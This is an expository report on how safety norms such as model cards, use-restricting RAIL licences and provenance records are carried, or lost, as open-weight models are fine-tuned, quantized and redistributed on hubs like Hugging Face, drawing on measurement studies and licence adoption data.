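# How Safety Norms Spread, or Fail to Spread, in Open Model-Sharing Communities

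## How open model sharing works and what it means for a norm to spread

Open model sharing means publishing an AI model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that other people can download, run and change the model. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, whatever its licence says about use. Most sharing happens on hubs, which are websites where users upload models for one another. The largest hub, Hugging Face, hosts many kinds of models, from translation systems to video generators. Civitai is a smaller hub that specialises in image and video generation, and many of its models are made by hobbyists.

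People who share models also have expectations of one another. Many think, for instance, that a developer should disclose a model's known risks, or that nobody should use an image model to make sexual pictures of real people. Expectations like these are safety norms. Developers write some of them into documents and licences, and build others into software or the weights themselves. What happens to a norm after the first upload depends on a long chain of people, most of whom have never met.

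### One release and its descendants

Suppose a company trains a language model and uploads the weights to Hugging Face with a licence and a model card, a document that describes how the model was made, its intended use, its limits and its risks. Other people then make derivatives of this base model in four main ways.

A fine-tune is a model trained further on new data. Someone with a few thousand legal questions and answers can specialise a general model for legal work, and the same procedure can change a model's tone or how readily it refuses requests. An adapter has a similar effect but is a much smaller file. The usual kind, a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves the base weights unchanged and stores a correction that the software adds when it runs the model. A weight matrix W becomes W + BA, where B and A are two thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8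 million numbers. With a rank of 8 (the width of the thin matrices), B and A together hold 65,536, or 0.4 percent as many. Civitai users can therefore trade a drawing style, or the likeness of a particular person, as a small add-on to an image model they already have.

Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks a model with 8 billion weights from about 16 gigabytes to a little over 4, small enough for many ordinary laptops to run. A merge combines the weights of two or more models without new training, in the simplest case by averaging them.

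Uploaders can record which model they started from, and researchers can use these records to draw family trees. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) does this with a snapshot of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. In one example, the tree for IBM's language model Granite 3.1 contains the base model and 146 derivatives, spread over five generations. Of the eighteen derivatives made directly from IBM's model, five are fine-tunes and thirteen are quantizations. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, have descendants of their own.

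So the other 128 models in the tree all descend from IBM's release through two fine-tunes. If the people who uploaded those two dropped a warning or trained away a safeguard, everyone further down started without it unless someone checked IBM's original. The thirteen quantizations had no such influence, however many people used them.

Laufer and colleagues found that quantizations and adapters are far less likely than fine-tunes to have offspring. Merges, which join two branches and so turn a tree into a network, are rarer than the other kinds of derivative. Most families are shallow, with many models made directly from one popular parent, though some lines run to nearly 40 generations. Depth matters for anything that has to be passed on at each step. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who makes a derivative has a 90 percent chance of carrying a notice over. About 66 percent of the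 copies would still have the notice after four steps, but fewer than 2 percent would after forty.

Fine-tuned models don't lose their parent's traits purely at random. Laufer and colleagues compared the metadata of related models (the structured labels for licence, language, task and so on) and found that two fine-tunes of one parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. Random copying errors would produce the opposite pattern. Uploaders who may never have heard of each other are making the same changes, such as loosening licences and shortening documentation, perhaps because they use the same tools and want to please the same audience. For anyone who hopes to spread a norm, this means that inheritance from the parent has less influence than a family tree might suggest, and that the tools and audience uploaders share have more.

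Software developers, at the end of the chain, build a chat application or a company's internal search tool on one of these models. Their programs can fetch a model by name in a line of code, so nobody has to open the page with the model card.

### The size of Hugging Face and its pending sale

In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive said in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that Hugging Face had more than 18 million users, more than 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and a million applications (Huang, 2026). Hugging Face's spring review of open-source AI reported 13 million users and just over 2 million models for 2025 (Hugging Face, 2026).

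Most of these models get little use, and about half have fewer than 200 downloads in total. Two closely connected sources disagree about how many models account for the bulk of the traffic. Hugging Face's review attributes 49.6 percent of all downloads to the 200 most downloaded models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), which supplied several of the review's charts, attributes the same share to 2,875 models, a group formed by pooling the top 200 from each week over 265 weeks. The paper explains its method, and the review's version is probably a misreading of the paper's result. Either way, a norm that reached a few thousand of the most downloaded models would cover about half of all downloads.

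Huang announced that Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. He promised that the hub would stay open to models from every developer, and that nobody would need Nvidia hardware to build or deploy on it. The sale has not closed. In October, the US Justice Department was asking whether it would give Nvidia control of a main distribution point for AI, and whether Nvidia could use the hub to hurt rivals, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). On December 4, the companies were still aiming to close in the first half of 2027 and needed regulators' clearance, according to *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (EconoTimes, 2026).

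The owner of a hub decides what information to request from uploaders and which models to remove. Huang says Nvidia's engineers could help improve safety, among other things, but his pledges concern openness and choice of hardware, and he makes no specific commitment about moderation.

### Who can still act, and when

Before release, the developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, choose the licence, make people ask for access, or keep the weights private. After publishing the weights, the developer loses most of these options. They can still correct the model card, release a better version or take the page down, but none of this changes the copies that people already have.

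The hub has more power during distribution, when it can require people to fill out a form to get a model, label the model, keep it out of search results or delete it. But it has little time to act. Hugging Face, citing research by Madiha Zahrah Choksi and colleagues, reports that interest in an open model tends to peak almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. For a typical model, a takedown that takes three months will come after most people who wanted the model have downloaded it.

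People who modify models have also become more influential. According to Hugging Face, the share of downloads going to models from independent or unaffiliated developers rose from 17 percent before 2022 to 39 percent in 2025. Longpre and colleagues describe a new layer of intermediaries who compress, adapt and repackage other people's base models. Among models created in the year to August 2025, lmstudio-community, an account that repackages models for a desktop application, had the largest share of downloads, at 16.4 percent. DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model had drawn wide attention that January, had 9.6 percent. Many users therefore get their copy from someone other than the developer, and that intermediary decides which documents and settings to include.

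The end user comes last. A company that offers a model only through its own website or programming interface can watch for abuse, change the model quickly and close accounts. By contrast, downloaded weights run without an internet connection, and neither the developer nor the hub can inspect, update or recall a copy on a private computer. The user can also upload that copy somewhere else. Its use is then limited only by any safeguards the developer managed to build into the weights, the default settings of the user's software, the law and the user's own conscience.

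### Four questions about a norm

"Spread" can mean several things, and disputes about whether safety norms work in open communities often depend on which meaning people have in mind. Four questions distinguish these meanings.

1. Is the norm stated? Somebody has to have put it in a card, a licence, a site rule or some other place where people can find it.
2. Is it passed on to derivatives? Here the evidence is in the fine-tunes, adapters, quantized copies and merges, which either carry the norm or don't.
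3. Is it followed? This concerns what people build, share and generate.
4. Would behaviour have differed without it?

A researcher with a web crawler can answer the first two questions for a million models in a few weeks, because the evidence is text on public pages. This is a large part of why so much of the research addresses only those questions. But text on a page is poor evidence of what people do. Someone who copies a model's whole folder also copies the licence file, whether or not they have read it, and a template can insert a paragraph on responsible use into a model's card even if the maker has never tested the model.

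High compliance with a norm doesn't show that the norm changed anyone's behaviour. Suppose a licence forbids medical diagnosis. Nine hundred of a thousand derivatives carry the clause, and a survey finds that 98 percent of the products built on those nine hundred do no diagnosis. Few products of any kind do diagnosis, however, and if 98 percent of the products built on similar models without the clause also do none, the clause has changed nothing. The norm's effect is the difference between the two rates, and for most norms nobody has measured the rate without the norm.

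Measuring a norm's effect requires comparing the same users before and after a rule changes, or similar models with and without a safeguard. These comparisons can still mislead because people choose their models. Cautious companies may prefer models with strict terms, so good conduct under those terms may partly reflect who signed up. Bans can also cause displacement, where banned models or users move to another site. If a hub deletes a thousand models and they reappear elsewhere with the same audience, the hub has fully enforced its norm but achieved little overall. The ban has more effect if, say, half the audience doesn't follow the models to the new site.

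In this report, a norm is paperwork if people display it but it doesn't change what they build, share or generate. Calling a norm paperwork requires evidence, just as calling it a success does. Where nobody has made the comparison, the answer to the fourth question is unknown. The four questions are not stages that a norm has to pass through in order. A safe default in a piece of software can change what millions of people do even if no one has told them about it, and a safeguard in a model's weights can pass into a derivative whose model card is blank.

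### What downloads and labels can establish

Hub data come up at every stage of this subject, and they have faults that matter more for some questions than for others.

Downloads are the usual measure of a model's use, but programs download models too. For example, the automated tests for vLLM, widely used software for running language models, download OPT-125M, a small, old model that hardly anyone uses. According to Longpre and colleagues, automated downloads like these inflate the totals for models from before 2023. They therefore counted at most one download per user per day, dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads, and for many purposes counted a download only if the model was less than a year old. These corrections are sensible, though the last one also excludes genuine use of older models. Four of the nine authors work at Hugging Face, and the daily count per user relied on internal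 records more precise than the public ones, so an outsider could not fully repeat the analysis.

Corrections like these can change which model ranks as the most downloaded. In the snapshot that Laufer and colleagues analysed, it was a detector of sexually explicit images. That detector is not in the top ten of the all-time ranking by Longpre and colleagues, which counts differently. People downstream may care about moderation, but the detector's popularity is weak evidence of it, because the count includes repeated downloads by automated systems and doesn't show what anybody does with an image once it is flagged. Likes are even weaker evidence, and Hugging Face itself cautions that they do not always reflect usage.

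Download counts can also understate use. A company can download a model once and use it to serve a million customers, and a copy passed between friends on a memory stick isn't counted.

Labels are weak in a different way, because uploaders supply them. Laufer and colleagues could trace only the parentage that people had logged on Hugging Face, so a fine-tune whose maker left the field empty is missing from its family. Someone who removes a model's safeguards and doesn't want to draw attention to the source has a reason to leave it empty. What counts as part of a family is also partly a matter of convention. Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, has more than 113,000 derivatives by one of Hugging Face's counts and more than 200,000 if one includes every model with a Qwen tag. When the site changes its forms, uploaders report different things, so a trend in the labels may result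 from the new forms.

For the first two questions, these problems are nuisances that a careful researcher can mostly work around. The third and fourth questions pose a more basic difficulty, because a hub doesn't record what people do with a model after they download it. Evidence of that has to come from images and text that appear in public, tests of the derivatives, interviews, or the rare occasions when a rule or a default changes and someone counts before and after.

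## Model cards and what happens to them when models are modified

Developers who want to warn people about a model usually do it in the model card. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019 while at Google. People then mostly compared models by one overall score on a test set, and Mitchell and her colleagues wanted developers to publish much more. *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2023) lists the nine sections of the original proposal: basic details of the model, its intended use, the factors that affect how well it works, the metrics, the evaluation data, the training data, the quantitative results, ethical considerations, and remaining caveats.

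In the factors section, the developer names the groups of people and the conditions that might matter, such as age or lighting, and in the results section reports the model's performance for each of them separately. One of Mitchell's two worked examples was a smile detector. If such a detector were right 95 percent of the time overall but only 80 percent of the time on older faces, readers would see the gap only in the separate results.

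A model card could make a model safer in two ways. It could inform users. For example, a hospital's programmer might read that nobody has tested the model on medical text, and pick another one. It could also make the developer examine the model, even if nobody ever reads the card. A developer who has to report how well a model works on older faces must first test it on them, and may then fix any problems they find.

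Hugging Face adopted the name "model card" but enforces little of the format. The hub displays the README file in each model's folder as its model card. The file starts with a block of machine-readable labels, followed by free text. The site offers a template and training materials, but Bhat and colleagues note that it doesn't check what people write before publishing it. Researchers who count models with cards are therefore counting README files, and the shortest one that Laufer and colleagues collected has 11 characters.

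### How common cards are

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, found cards for 32,111 of the 74,970 models on Hugging Face as of October 1, 2022. That is 42.8 percent, though the paper's text says 44.2. The models with cards drew 90.5 percent of all downloads. In the 2025 data of Laufer and colleagues, 67 percent of models had cards. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, found cards for 498 of the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026.

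Large companies tend to write cards, and they also make many of the models that people want anyway, so the 90.5 percent figure is not proof that cards attract users. Much of the software for making derivatives now writes a card automatically, so the rise from 2022 to 2025 does not necessarily mean that uploaders became more conscientious. Half of the cards in the 2025 data have fewer than about 240 words.

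### What the cards leave out

Liang and colleagues also checked which sections the 32,111 cards contained. About three quarters described the training, but only 17.4 percent had a section on limitations and 15.4 percent had one on evaluation. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 39 percent had a limitations section and 47 percent had an evaluation section. Of the sections on uses, only 8.1 percent covered misuse or unsuitable uses.

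Later audits differ on how common safety information is, largely because they cover different models and count different things. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, ran an automatic tool over 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each and found that information on limitations and responsible use was sparse or missing. The tool builds machine-readable inventories and may miss warnings written in ordinary prose. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, found some kind of safety evaluation in about 65 of 100 Hugging Face cards, compared with more than 90 for architecture, computing requirements and performance metrics. Chae and colleagues found safety-related content in the documentation of 75.2 percent of the 500 most downloaded models.

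The figures of 65 and 75 percent are less reassuring than they look. Mamirov and colleagues separated cards with specific, usable information from cards that only mentioned a subject, and found that many treated safety evaluation superficially. Chae and colleagues complain that safety sections often warn that a model may produce harmful content without describing the tests, the failures the developer saw, or the conditions under which the safeguards stop working. Such a warning doesn't help someone choose a model for a children's homework app, since it is true of practically every language model.

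Even good information in model cards can be hard to find because section titles vary so much. Mamirov and colleagues read 100 cards and found 947 different section titles, including 97 for usage information alone. Anyone comparing ten models on one safety question has to read ten differently organised documents.

Chae and colleagues found that the amount of safety-related text in a model's card depended mostly on who made the model. Meta's and Google's cards had plenty, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models had little. Popularity explained less than 1 percent of the variation. Liang and colleagues found that the most downloaded models have fuller cards. Both findings can be true, because Chae and colleagues looked only within the top 500, while Liang and colleagues compared the top models with all the others, few of which have careful cards.

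A 2022 study by Bhat and colleagues offers some evidence on whether Hugging Face's promotion of model cards changed what people write. They scored 132 documents on 22 yes-or-no questions about their contents: 50 from popular Hugging Face models, 24 from GitHub projects that had chosen to use the card format, 28 from companies, and 30 ordinary GitHub README files that never mentioned model cards. On average, the Hugging Face cards contained about as much as the ordinary README files, and only one of the 50 discussed ethics or bias. The company cards and the GitHub projects' cards covered more.

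The groups contain different kinds of developers, so this comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment would be. Still, the Hugging Face cards were no better than the ordinary files, which suggests that calling the file a model card didn't change people's habits much.

### From parent to derivative

Someone who uploads a derivative starts a new page and decides what to put on it. Laufer and colleagues compared parent models and derivatives that both had cards, and found that the derivative's card was on average about half as long, or roughly 5,000 characters shorter. About 30 percent of derivatives had cards containing the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". The researchers saw these phrases in the cards of fine-tunes and adapters but not in those of quantizations or merges, which suggests that training software inserts them.

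Training software can generate part of a model card automatically because it already records the base model, the data, how fast the weights were adjusted, how many times training went through the data, and the error measured along the way. When the user saves or uploads the model, the software puts these values into a template and writes the README file that serves as the card. Trainer, Hugging Face's widely used training tool, can do this. The software has no information about who should use the model or how it responds to dangerous requests, so it prints a placeholder under headings such as intended uses and limitations. The uploader can leave the placeholder there, and the model still counts as having a card.

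Templates can also spread a disclosure that people would otherwise skip. In the 2022 data, only 639 cards had a section on environmental impact, and 542 of those sections matched the text that two automatic training tools, AutoNLP and AutoTrain, insert along with an estimate of carbon emissions. This method worked because the tools could estimate emissions without anyone's input. A training tool could in principle also send the finished model a standard set of harmful requests and print the share it refused, though this would take extra computing time and might embarrass the uploader.

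Some uploaders copy the parent's card and add to it. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) gives the example of a quantized copy of Meta's Llama 2 chat model, whose card combines text about the original and the compressed version. This is sensible for a quantized copy, because the uploader has tried to change the model as little as possible. In a fine-tune, the copied text can be wrong. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that even well-meant fine-tuning can bring out harmful behaviour in a model that was fairly safe before. Safety results copied from the parent's card were measured on the parent and may not hold for the fine-tune.

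Length is therefore a rough measure of what a card loses. Three sentences reporting a new safety test would be more useful than ten copied pages. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) measured content more directly. It collected 1,253 fine-tunes and adapters of one small Llama model, kept the 521 cards that passed a keyword filter, and used a language model to classify what each card documented. By this count, 436 cards described the training method, 422 the task, and 148 the data. Only 60 mentioned a safety intention or measure, which is 12 percent of the classified cards and 5 percent of the whole collection. The language model was small and may have made mistakes, and the filter may have discarded some cards with relevant text. But such errors would not easily explain why so many more cards described the training method than mentioned safety.

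If a modified model's card has little information, a reader could check the parent model's card, provided the modified model names its parent. Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation*, tried to trace these links for 760,460 models in July 2024. Only 15.4 percent named a base model, which some models don't have, and only 9.9 percent named a dataset, though every trained model has training data.

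Many of the links that did exist were unreliable. People refer to models by name, and names change. The researchers could not match 2,501 of the declared base models to anything on the hub. In 16,477 cases the uploader had left out the owner's name, which can make it unclear which model is meant. For instance, 39 other models share the name of the popular "roberta-base". Another 675 models were listed as their own parent.

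Even when a link to a model card works, the card may contain little information. One of OpenAI's image-recognition models had 5.8 million downloads, but its card listed almost nothing beyond training settings and software versions. Hugging Face staff had written the cards for two of Microsoft's models because Microsoft's team hadn't.

### The experiment with 42 models

Liang and colleagues tested whether model cards change what users do by adding cards to models that lacked them and tracking the downloads.

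The researchers chose 42 models from the 5,000 most downloaded on Hugging Face. Each model dated from 2021 or 2022 and had no card or a card of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote a detailed card for each. The new cards averaged about 600 words and took 40 minutes each, or 28 hours in total. The team uploaded 26 of them in the week of November 7, 2022 and the other 16 a week later. For comparison, they randomly selected 92 models that met the same conditions and left their pages unchanged.

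The researchers compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and the three weeks after. They divided each model's figures by its own earlier average, so that a giant would not drown out the rest. Then they used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (treated after − treated before) − (control after − control before)

Subtracting the change in the control group removes anything that affected all models alike, such as a general rise in traffic.

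In the batch of 16 models, downloads rose by 29.0 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 10.6 to 47.5 percent), while the control group showed no significant change. The difference between the groups had a p-value of 0.01. In the batch of 26, downloads rose by 2.2 percent, against 2.4 percent in the control group, so the estimated effect was almost zero. The average rise across all 42 models was about 12 percent, and nearly all of it came from the smaller batch.

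Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have masked the effect in the larger batch. This isn't very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell on November 24 that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and the control models went through the same holiday. With so few models, an unrelated burst of interest in two or three of them could produce much of the 29 percent. The experiment gives some reason to think that a good card can bring in users, and the researchers call for larger trials.

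Even if detailed cards do increase downloads, that doesn't show safer use, because a download doesn't reveal how someone uses the model. A detailed card usually explains how to run the model, which makes it more attractive to careful and careless users alike. A warning that worked would sometimes reduce downloads, because people with unsuitable projects would go elsewhere. If a card attracted 40 new users and turned away 10 who had planned to do something the model does badly, downloads would rise by 30. They would also rise by 30 if the card attracted 30 new users and everyone ignored the warning, so nobody could tell from the total whether the warning had worked.

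A much larger study has the same limitation and did not include an intervention. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 66,909 Hugging Face models and compared the most popular tenth with the least popular four fifths. Popular models had longer cards, with more code examples and more links to GitHub and research papers. Longer cards may attract users, or the makers of popular models may take more trouble over their cards, and the data can't show which explanation is right. Still, the obvious lesson for a developer who wants downloads is to add code examples, which don't make anyone more careful.

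### Prompting developers to write better cards

The second route to safety, in which writing the card makes developers look harder at their own work, has been tested even less. Bhat and colleagues tried it with DocML, a tool that works inside computational notebooks, where data scientists mix code, results and comments. A panel beside the code shows the sections of a model card. Hovering over a heading brings up a description of what belongs there, and some headings link to good examples. DocML reminds users about any empty sections when they try to export the card.

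All sixteen participants had shared at least one model before. The researchers randomly assigned eight to use DocML and eight to use an ordinary notebook. Everyone learned about the model card format beforehand. The participants received a notebook with a poor, incomplete card and had about 20 minutes for each of two tasks. In the first, they chose between two models and completed the documentation. In the second, they built a new model and updated the card to match.

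Three of the eight people with DocML added something about ethics, and none of the eight without it did. One described the model's sensitive features and how deploying it might affect two groups of people. The other two noted that it used race and ethnicity. However, the tool did not make people more accurate. The researchers had planted three mismatches between the card and the notebook, and the DocML group made nine corrections in total, while the control group made ten.

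Three people in the DocML group wrote about ethics and none in the other group did, which is suggestive, but the study had only sixteen participants. If those three would have written about ethics with either tool, there was still a one in ten chance that all of them would land in the DocML group. Bhat and colleagues also point out that a lab is a poor place to study prompting, since the researchers had just reminded both groups that model cards exist. At work, months after people hear about the format, an open panel might make more difference, or they might learn to ignore it.

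The result also concerns only what people wrote. Writing down that a model uses race is a first step toward asking whether it should, but the study offers no evidence that anyone took the next step. To find out, researchers would have to follow developers for months and see whether those with the panel ran more tests, dropped more features or held back more models.

### Safety tests in recent releases

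Derivatives can only pass on what the first developer reports, so the documents for major releases matter a great deal. Casper and colleagues examined ten widely downloaded language model families from 2025, one from each of the ten leading organisations. They searched the technical reports and model cards for five kinds of safeguard that matter especially when the weights are public.

Six of the ten reported filtering or choosing training data for safety, with descriptions ranging from a sentence or two to a full section. None mentioned training the model to resist tampering, releasing it in stages, or methods for tracing copies. Only OpenAI's gpt-oss came with tests of deliberately fine-tuning the model for harm, which OpenAI covered in a separate paper. The researchers also checked six image and video generators commonly used for deepfakes. Two had a few sentences on choosing safe data,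 and the other four had nothing in any of the five categories.

Casper and colleagues did not judge the quality of what developers reported, and they warn that a developer may have done something without mentioning it. They also left out ordinary safety testing, such as checking how often the unmodified model refuses harmful requests, because developers of closed models do that too. Several of the companies they studied publish such results. But someone about to fine-tune a model needs to know how well its safeguards hold up under fine-tuning, and only OpenAI in this group reported a test of that.

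### Whether readers act on cards

Nobody appears to have published a study of how many people on a model hub read the safety section of a card, or whether those who do behave differently afterwards. The closest evidence is a laboratory study, *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), in which twenty analysts without specialist training used a prototype interactive card. It helped them understand how the model behaved and what that meant for their work. The researchers concluded that documentation "can spark ethical thinking, but will never substitute for it". But these volunteers had been asked to look at a card, which a programmer downloading a model can skip.

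Research on other kinds of disclosure gives some reason to doubt that model cards will inform their readers. Chae and colleagues, who want fuller cards, respond to the objection that nutrition labels and privacy notices often fail to inform the people they are meant for. They argue that model cards are meant for developers, who are more technically capable than ordinary consumers. This is a fair answer for a company with a compliance team, but less persuasive for a hobbyist who wants to get a model running quickly. Even an expert can learn little from a general warning or a placeholder.

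Chae and colleagues list the effect of such documents on misuse as an open question, and suggest controlled experiments with downstream developers. In one fairly cheap version, researchers could give two groups of programmers the same task and the same choice of models, one of which has a known defect. That model's card would include a specific warning about the defect for only one group. The researchers could then count how many people in each group choose the defective model without testing for the problem.

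## Licences that restrict how a model may be used

A model card can warn people against a use, but they can ignore the warning without breaking any agreement. A licence can make the same warning a condition of using the model. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a weather-forecasting model trained on data from the northeastern United States. The model's documentation reports very poor results elsewhere, so the paper's sample clause forbids using it for forecasts outside the region. A company that relied on the model for storm alerts in Texas would be breaking the licence.

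Copyright owners can stop other people from copying or adapting a work, so they can attach conditions when they give permission. Ordinary open-source licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 let people use a work for any purpose, mainly on condition that they keep the licence text and copyright notices with it. Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), the best-known family of use-restricting licences, add a list of forbidden uses.

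Contractor and colleagues wrote a sample licence by adapting Apache 2.0. Anyone may copy, change and redistribute the work for free. In return, they agree not to use it, or anything they derive from it, for purposes such as spreading propaganda or altering someone's likeness to damage their reputation. Anyone who distributes any part of the work must include a complete copy of the licence. If Anna fine-tunes a model under this licence and uploads the result, and Ben uploads a quantized version of it, Anna has to give Ben the licence, and Ben has to give it to everyone who downloads his version. Copyleft licences such as the GPL use a similar rule to keep software open source as people modify it.

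If a user breaks the terms, the owner can end their permission, demand that they destroy their copies, and sue for breach of contract or copyright infringement. The sample licence also lets the owner disable the software through instructions built into it, but an ordinary file of weights has no such instructions.

An OpenRAIL licence allows any use that isn't on its list of forbidden uses, while a ResearchRAIL licence allows only research. Meta's licences for its Llama models and Google's terms for its Gemma models have had similar lists without the RAIL name. Some researchers count them as RAIL licences and others don't, so adoption figures from different studies don't always measure the same thing.

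### What the clauses forbid

BigScience, an international research collaboration, wrote an early OpenRAIL licence for its language model BLOOM. Among other things, the licence forbids using the model to break the law, to spread verifiably false information in order to harm others, or to predict whether someone will commit a crime.

*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) compares three developers' rules on harassment. BigScience's users may not use the model "to defame, disparage or otherwise harass others". Under Meta's policy for Llama 2 and 3, users could not "engage in, promote, incite, or facilitate" harassment, abuse, threats or bullying. Google's policy for Gemma prohibited generating content that may harm people or promote harm to them, for example by encouraging hatred.

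These clauses have similar aims but could lead to different answers. A team that generates thousands of insults to train a filter for abusive messages harasses nobody, so it seems safe under BigScience's and Meta's wording. Google's clause concerns the content itself, so a cautious lawyer might hesitate to approve the work. BigScience's wording has a different problem, because a harsh restaurant review disparages someone, and presumably few people think a licence should forbid it.

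The lists also cover different subjects. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) sorted 77 clauses from seven licences into 22 kinds. Almost all the licences dealt with discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, but only some covered medicine or military work. For instance, BigScience's licence restricted medical advice, while Llama 2's restricted weapons development and required people to tell their users about known dangers. Some terms had nothing to do with safety, such as Llama 2's requirement that companies with more than 700 million monthly users get a separate licence.

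Developers can also put together their own list of restrictions. The same research group runs a website that generates RAIL licences with ten compulsory clauses and up to fifteen optional ones. People created 308 licences there in fourteen months, and about half customised the clauses. They most often chose clauses on deception, lawbreaking and malware, and least often those on death or bodily harm.

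This variety causes trouble for people who combine models. Someone who merges three models with different licences probably has to obey every restriction in all of them. McDuff and colleagues therefore want a standard set of clauses that developers can adapt to specialised fields such as medicine.

### The open-source objection

Many open-source developers think a licence should never restrict what people do with software. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source and approves licences, doesn't allow licences to discriminate against any person, group or field of work. A RAIL licence therefore isn't open source, even if it lets people copy, study and sell the model. The initiative accepts that "giving everyone freedom means giving evil people freedom, too."

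That line appears in Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open source project from being used for evil* (2022), an essay by the researcher David Gray Widder, which also describes the Free Software Foundation's position. The foundation opposes even a clause against torture because it thinks nobody could enforce one. If such clauses were enforceable, one developer might forbid use in war and another in meat production. Because a program often has dozens of components by different people, the foundation argues, complying with every restriction would become practically impossible, and users would turn to proprietary software.

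*Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (Widder, Nafus and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews with eleven members of an open-source project that makes software for deepfakes, videos that put one person's face on another person's body. A 2019 study had found that 96 percent of deepfakes online were non-consensual pornography. The project's leaders publicly opposed such uses, but their software had a GPL licence, which lets people run it for any purpose.

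The leaders regretted how little control they had, yet nobody seriously considered another licence. One moderator thought that giving up open source would "kill the project" because volunteers would stop contributing. Several participants also saw no point in adding a pornography filter, since anyone could read the code and remove the filter. One leader feared that users would move to a copy of the project run by people with no ethical rules.

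Instead, the leaders tried to influence people through the help they gave. Making a convincing deepfake took skill, and beginners often needed advice. The leaders refused to help with pornographic projects and banned people who asked. But one leader sometimes overlooked evidence of pornographic use in crash reports because the reports helped him improve the software.

Widder and colleagues chose this unusual project for its public stand on ethics, and its developers may have described their own conduct generously in interviews. But if even these developers, who worried about misuse and had a reputation to protect, wouldn't restrict use through a licence, less worried ones seem unlikely to. One participant doubted the common view that restrictions are useless. He thought that a technical barrier, which a licence clause does not provide, would stop many people who only wanted the finished video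 and couldn't program.

RAIL's proponents reply that developers who can't restrict how a model is used will often not release it at all. Contractor and colleagues point to OpenAI, which at first published only a small version of its GPT-2 model because it feared misuse. A developer with similar worries could use a RAIL licence to share the full model. McDuff and colleagues add that they want use clauses to be an option and don't think every licence should have them.

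This is a good answer to the charge that RAIL makes AI less open, but only for developers who would otherwise keep their models private. It also doesn't address the Free Software Foundation's doubts about enforcement.

### How many models have these licences

In January 2024, 41,700 models on Hugging Face had RAIL licences, according to the 2024 study by McDuff and colleagues. That was 24.0 percent of the 174,163 models with any licence, up from 1 percent in September 2022. RAIL had become the second most common type of licence, after Apache, but it ranked fourth by downloads.

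Many uploaders may have kept the licence of the model they had modified, so the rise probably doesn't reflect 41,700 separate decisions about ethics. Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, came out under a use-restricting licence in 2022, and text-to-image models were the most common kind of model with such terms.

In a 2025 study of 1.7 million models, McDuff and colleagues reported that 12.1 percent had RAIL licences and 61.5 percent had open-source ones. These must be percentages of the almost 650,000 models with a licence, because 61.5 percent of 1.7 million would be more than a million. RAIL licences therefore covered about 79,000 models, or less than 5 percent of the hub. McDuff and colleagues describe adoption as increasing. The number of RAIL models had almost doubled since January 2024, but their share of licensed models had halved.

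*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a broader definition and found a higher share. In April 2025, 19.0 percent of licensed models had a machine-learning licence, meaning one written specifically for AI models. This category probably includes more company licences than McDuff's count. RAIL and Llama 2 models together had a 26 percent share in January 2024, so the broader category's share seems to have fallen too.

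By May 2026, Hugging Face had about 2.9 million models, almost 70 percent of them without a licence, according to RedMonk's *License Distribution on Hugging Face*. More than two thirds of the nearly one million licensed models had a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative. Apache was about two and a half times as common as MIT, and OpenRAIL came third. The remaining licensed models, less than a third, included those with Creative Commons or unclear licences as well as those with use-restricting ones. At most about 11 percent of all models on the hub therefore had use restrictions, and the true figure is probably much lower.

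Under copyright law, a missing licence normally means that only the owner has permission to copy or modify the work. Many models without a licence are probably experiments that hardly anyone else uses, but people who do download them can't be paying much attention to licences.

### Developers who dropped their restrictions

DeepSeek put use restrictions on its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT licence, which has none. By 2025, Alibaba's Qwen, IBM's Granite, Microsoft's Phi and Mistral's main models also had open-source licences, according to McDuff and colleagues. People who build on these open-source releases inherit no list of forbidden uses.

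Chinese laboratories didn't all make the same choice. McDuff and colleagues still listed Tencent's Hunyuan-Large and MiniMax-01 among the models with use restrictions. Licence names can also mislead. Some releases of the Chinese model Kimi and some Mistral releases have a "Modified MIT License", but RedMonk points out that the changes make it neither MIT nor open source.

Stable Diffusion was first released with use restrictions, then under an open-source licence, and then under a RAIL licence again. Microsoft took a middle way with Phi. It licenses the model for any use but asks people in the model card to obey the law and take care in high-risk settings.

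Developers may make such changes because open-source licences are familiar to companies and easy to combine with other software. McDuff and colleagues suggest that untested clauses create uncertainty. Competition probably matters too, since a company's lawyers will have less work with a model that has no list of forbidden uses than with an equally good one that has such a list.

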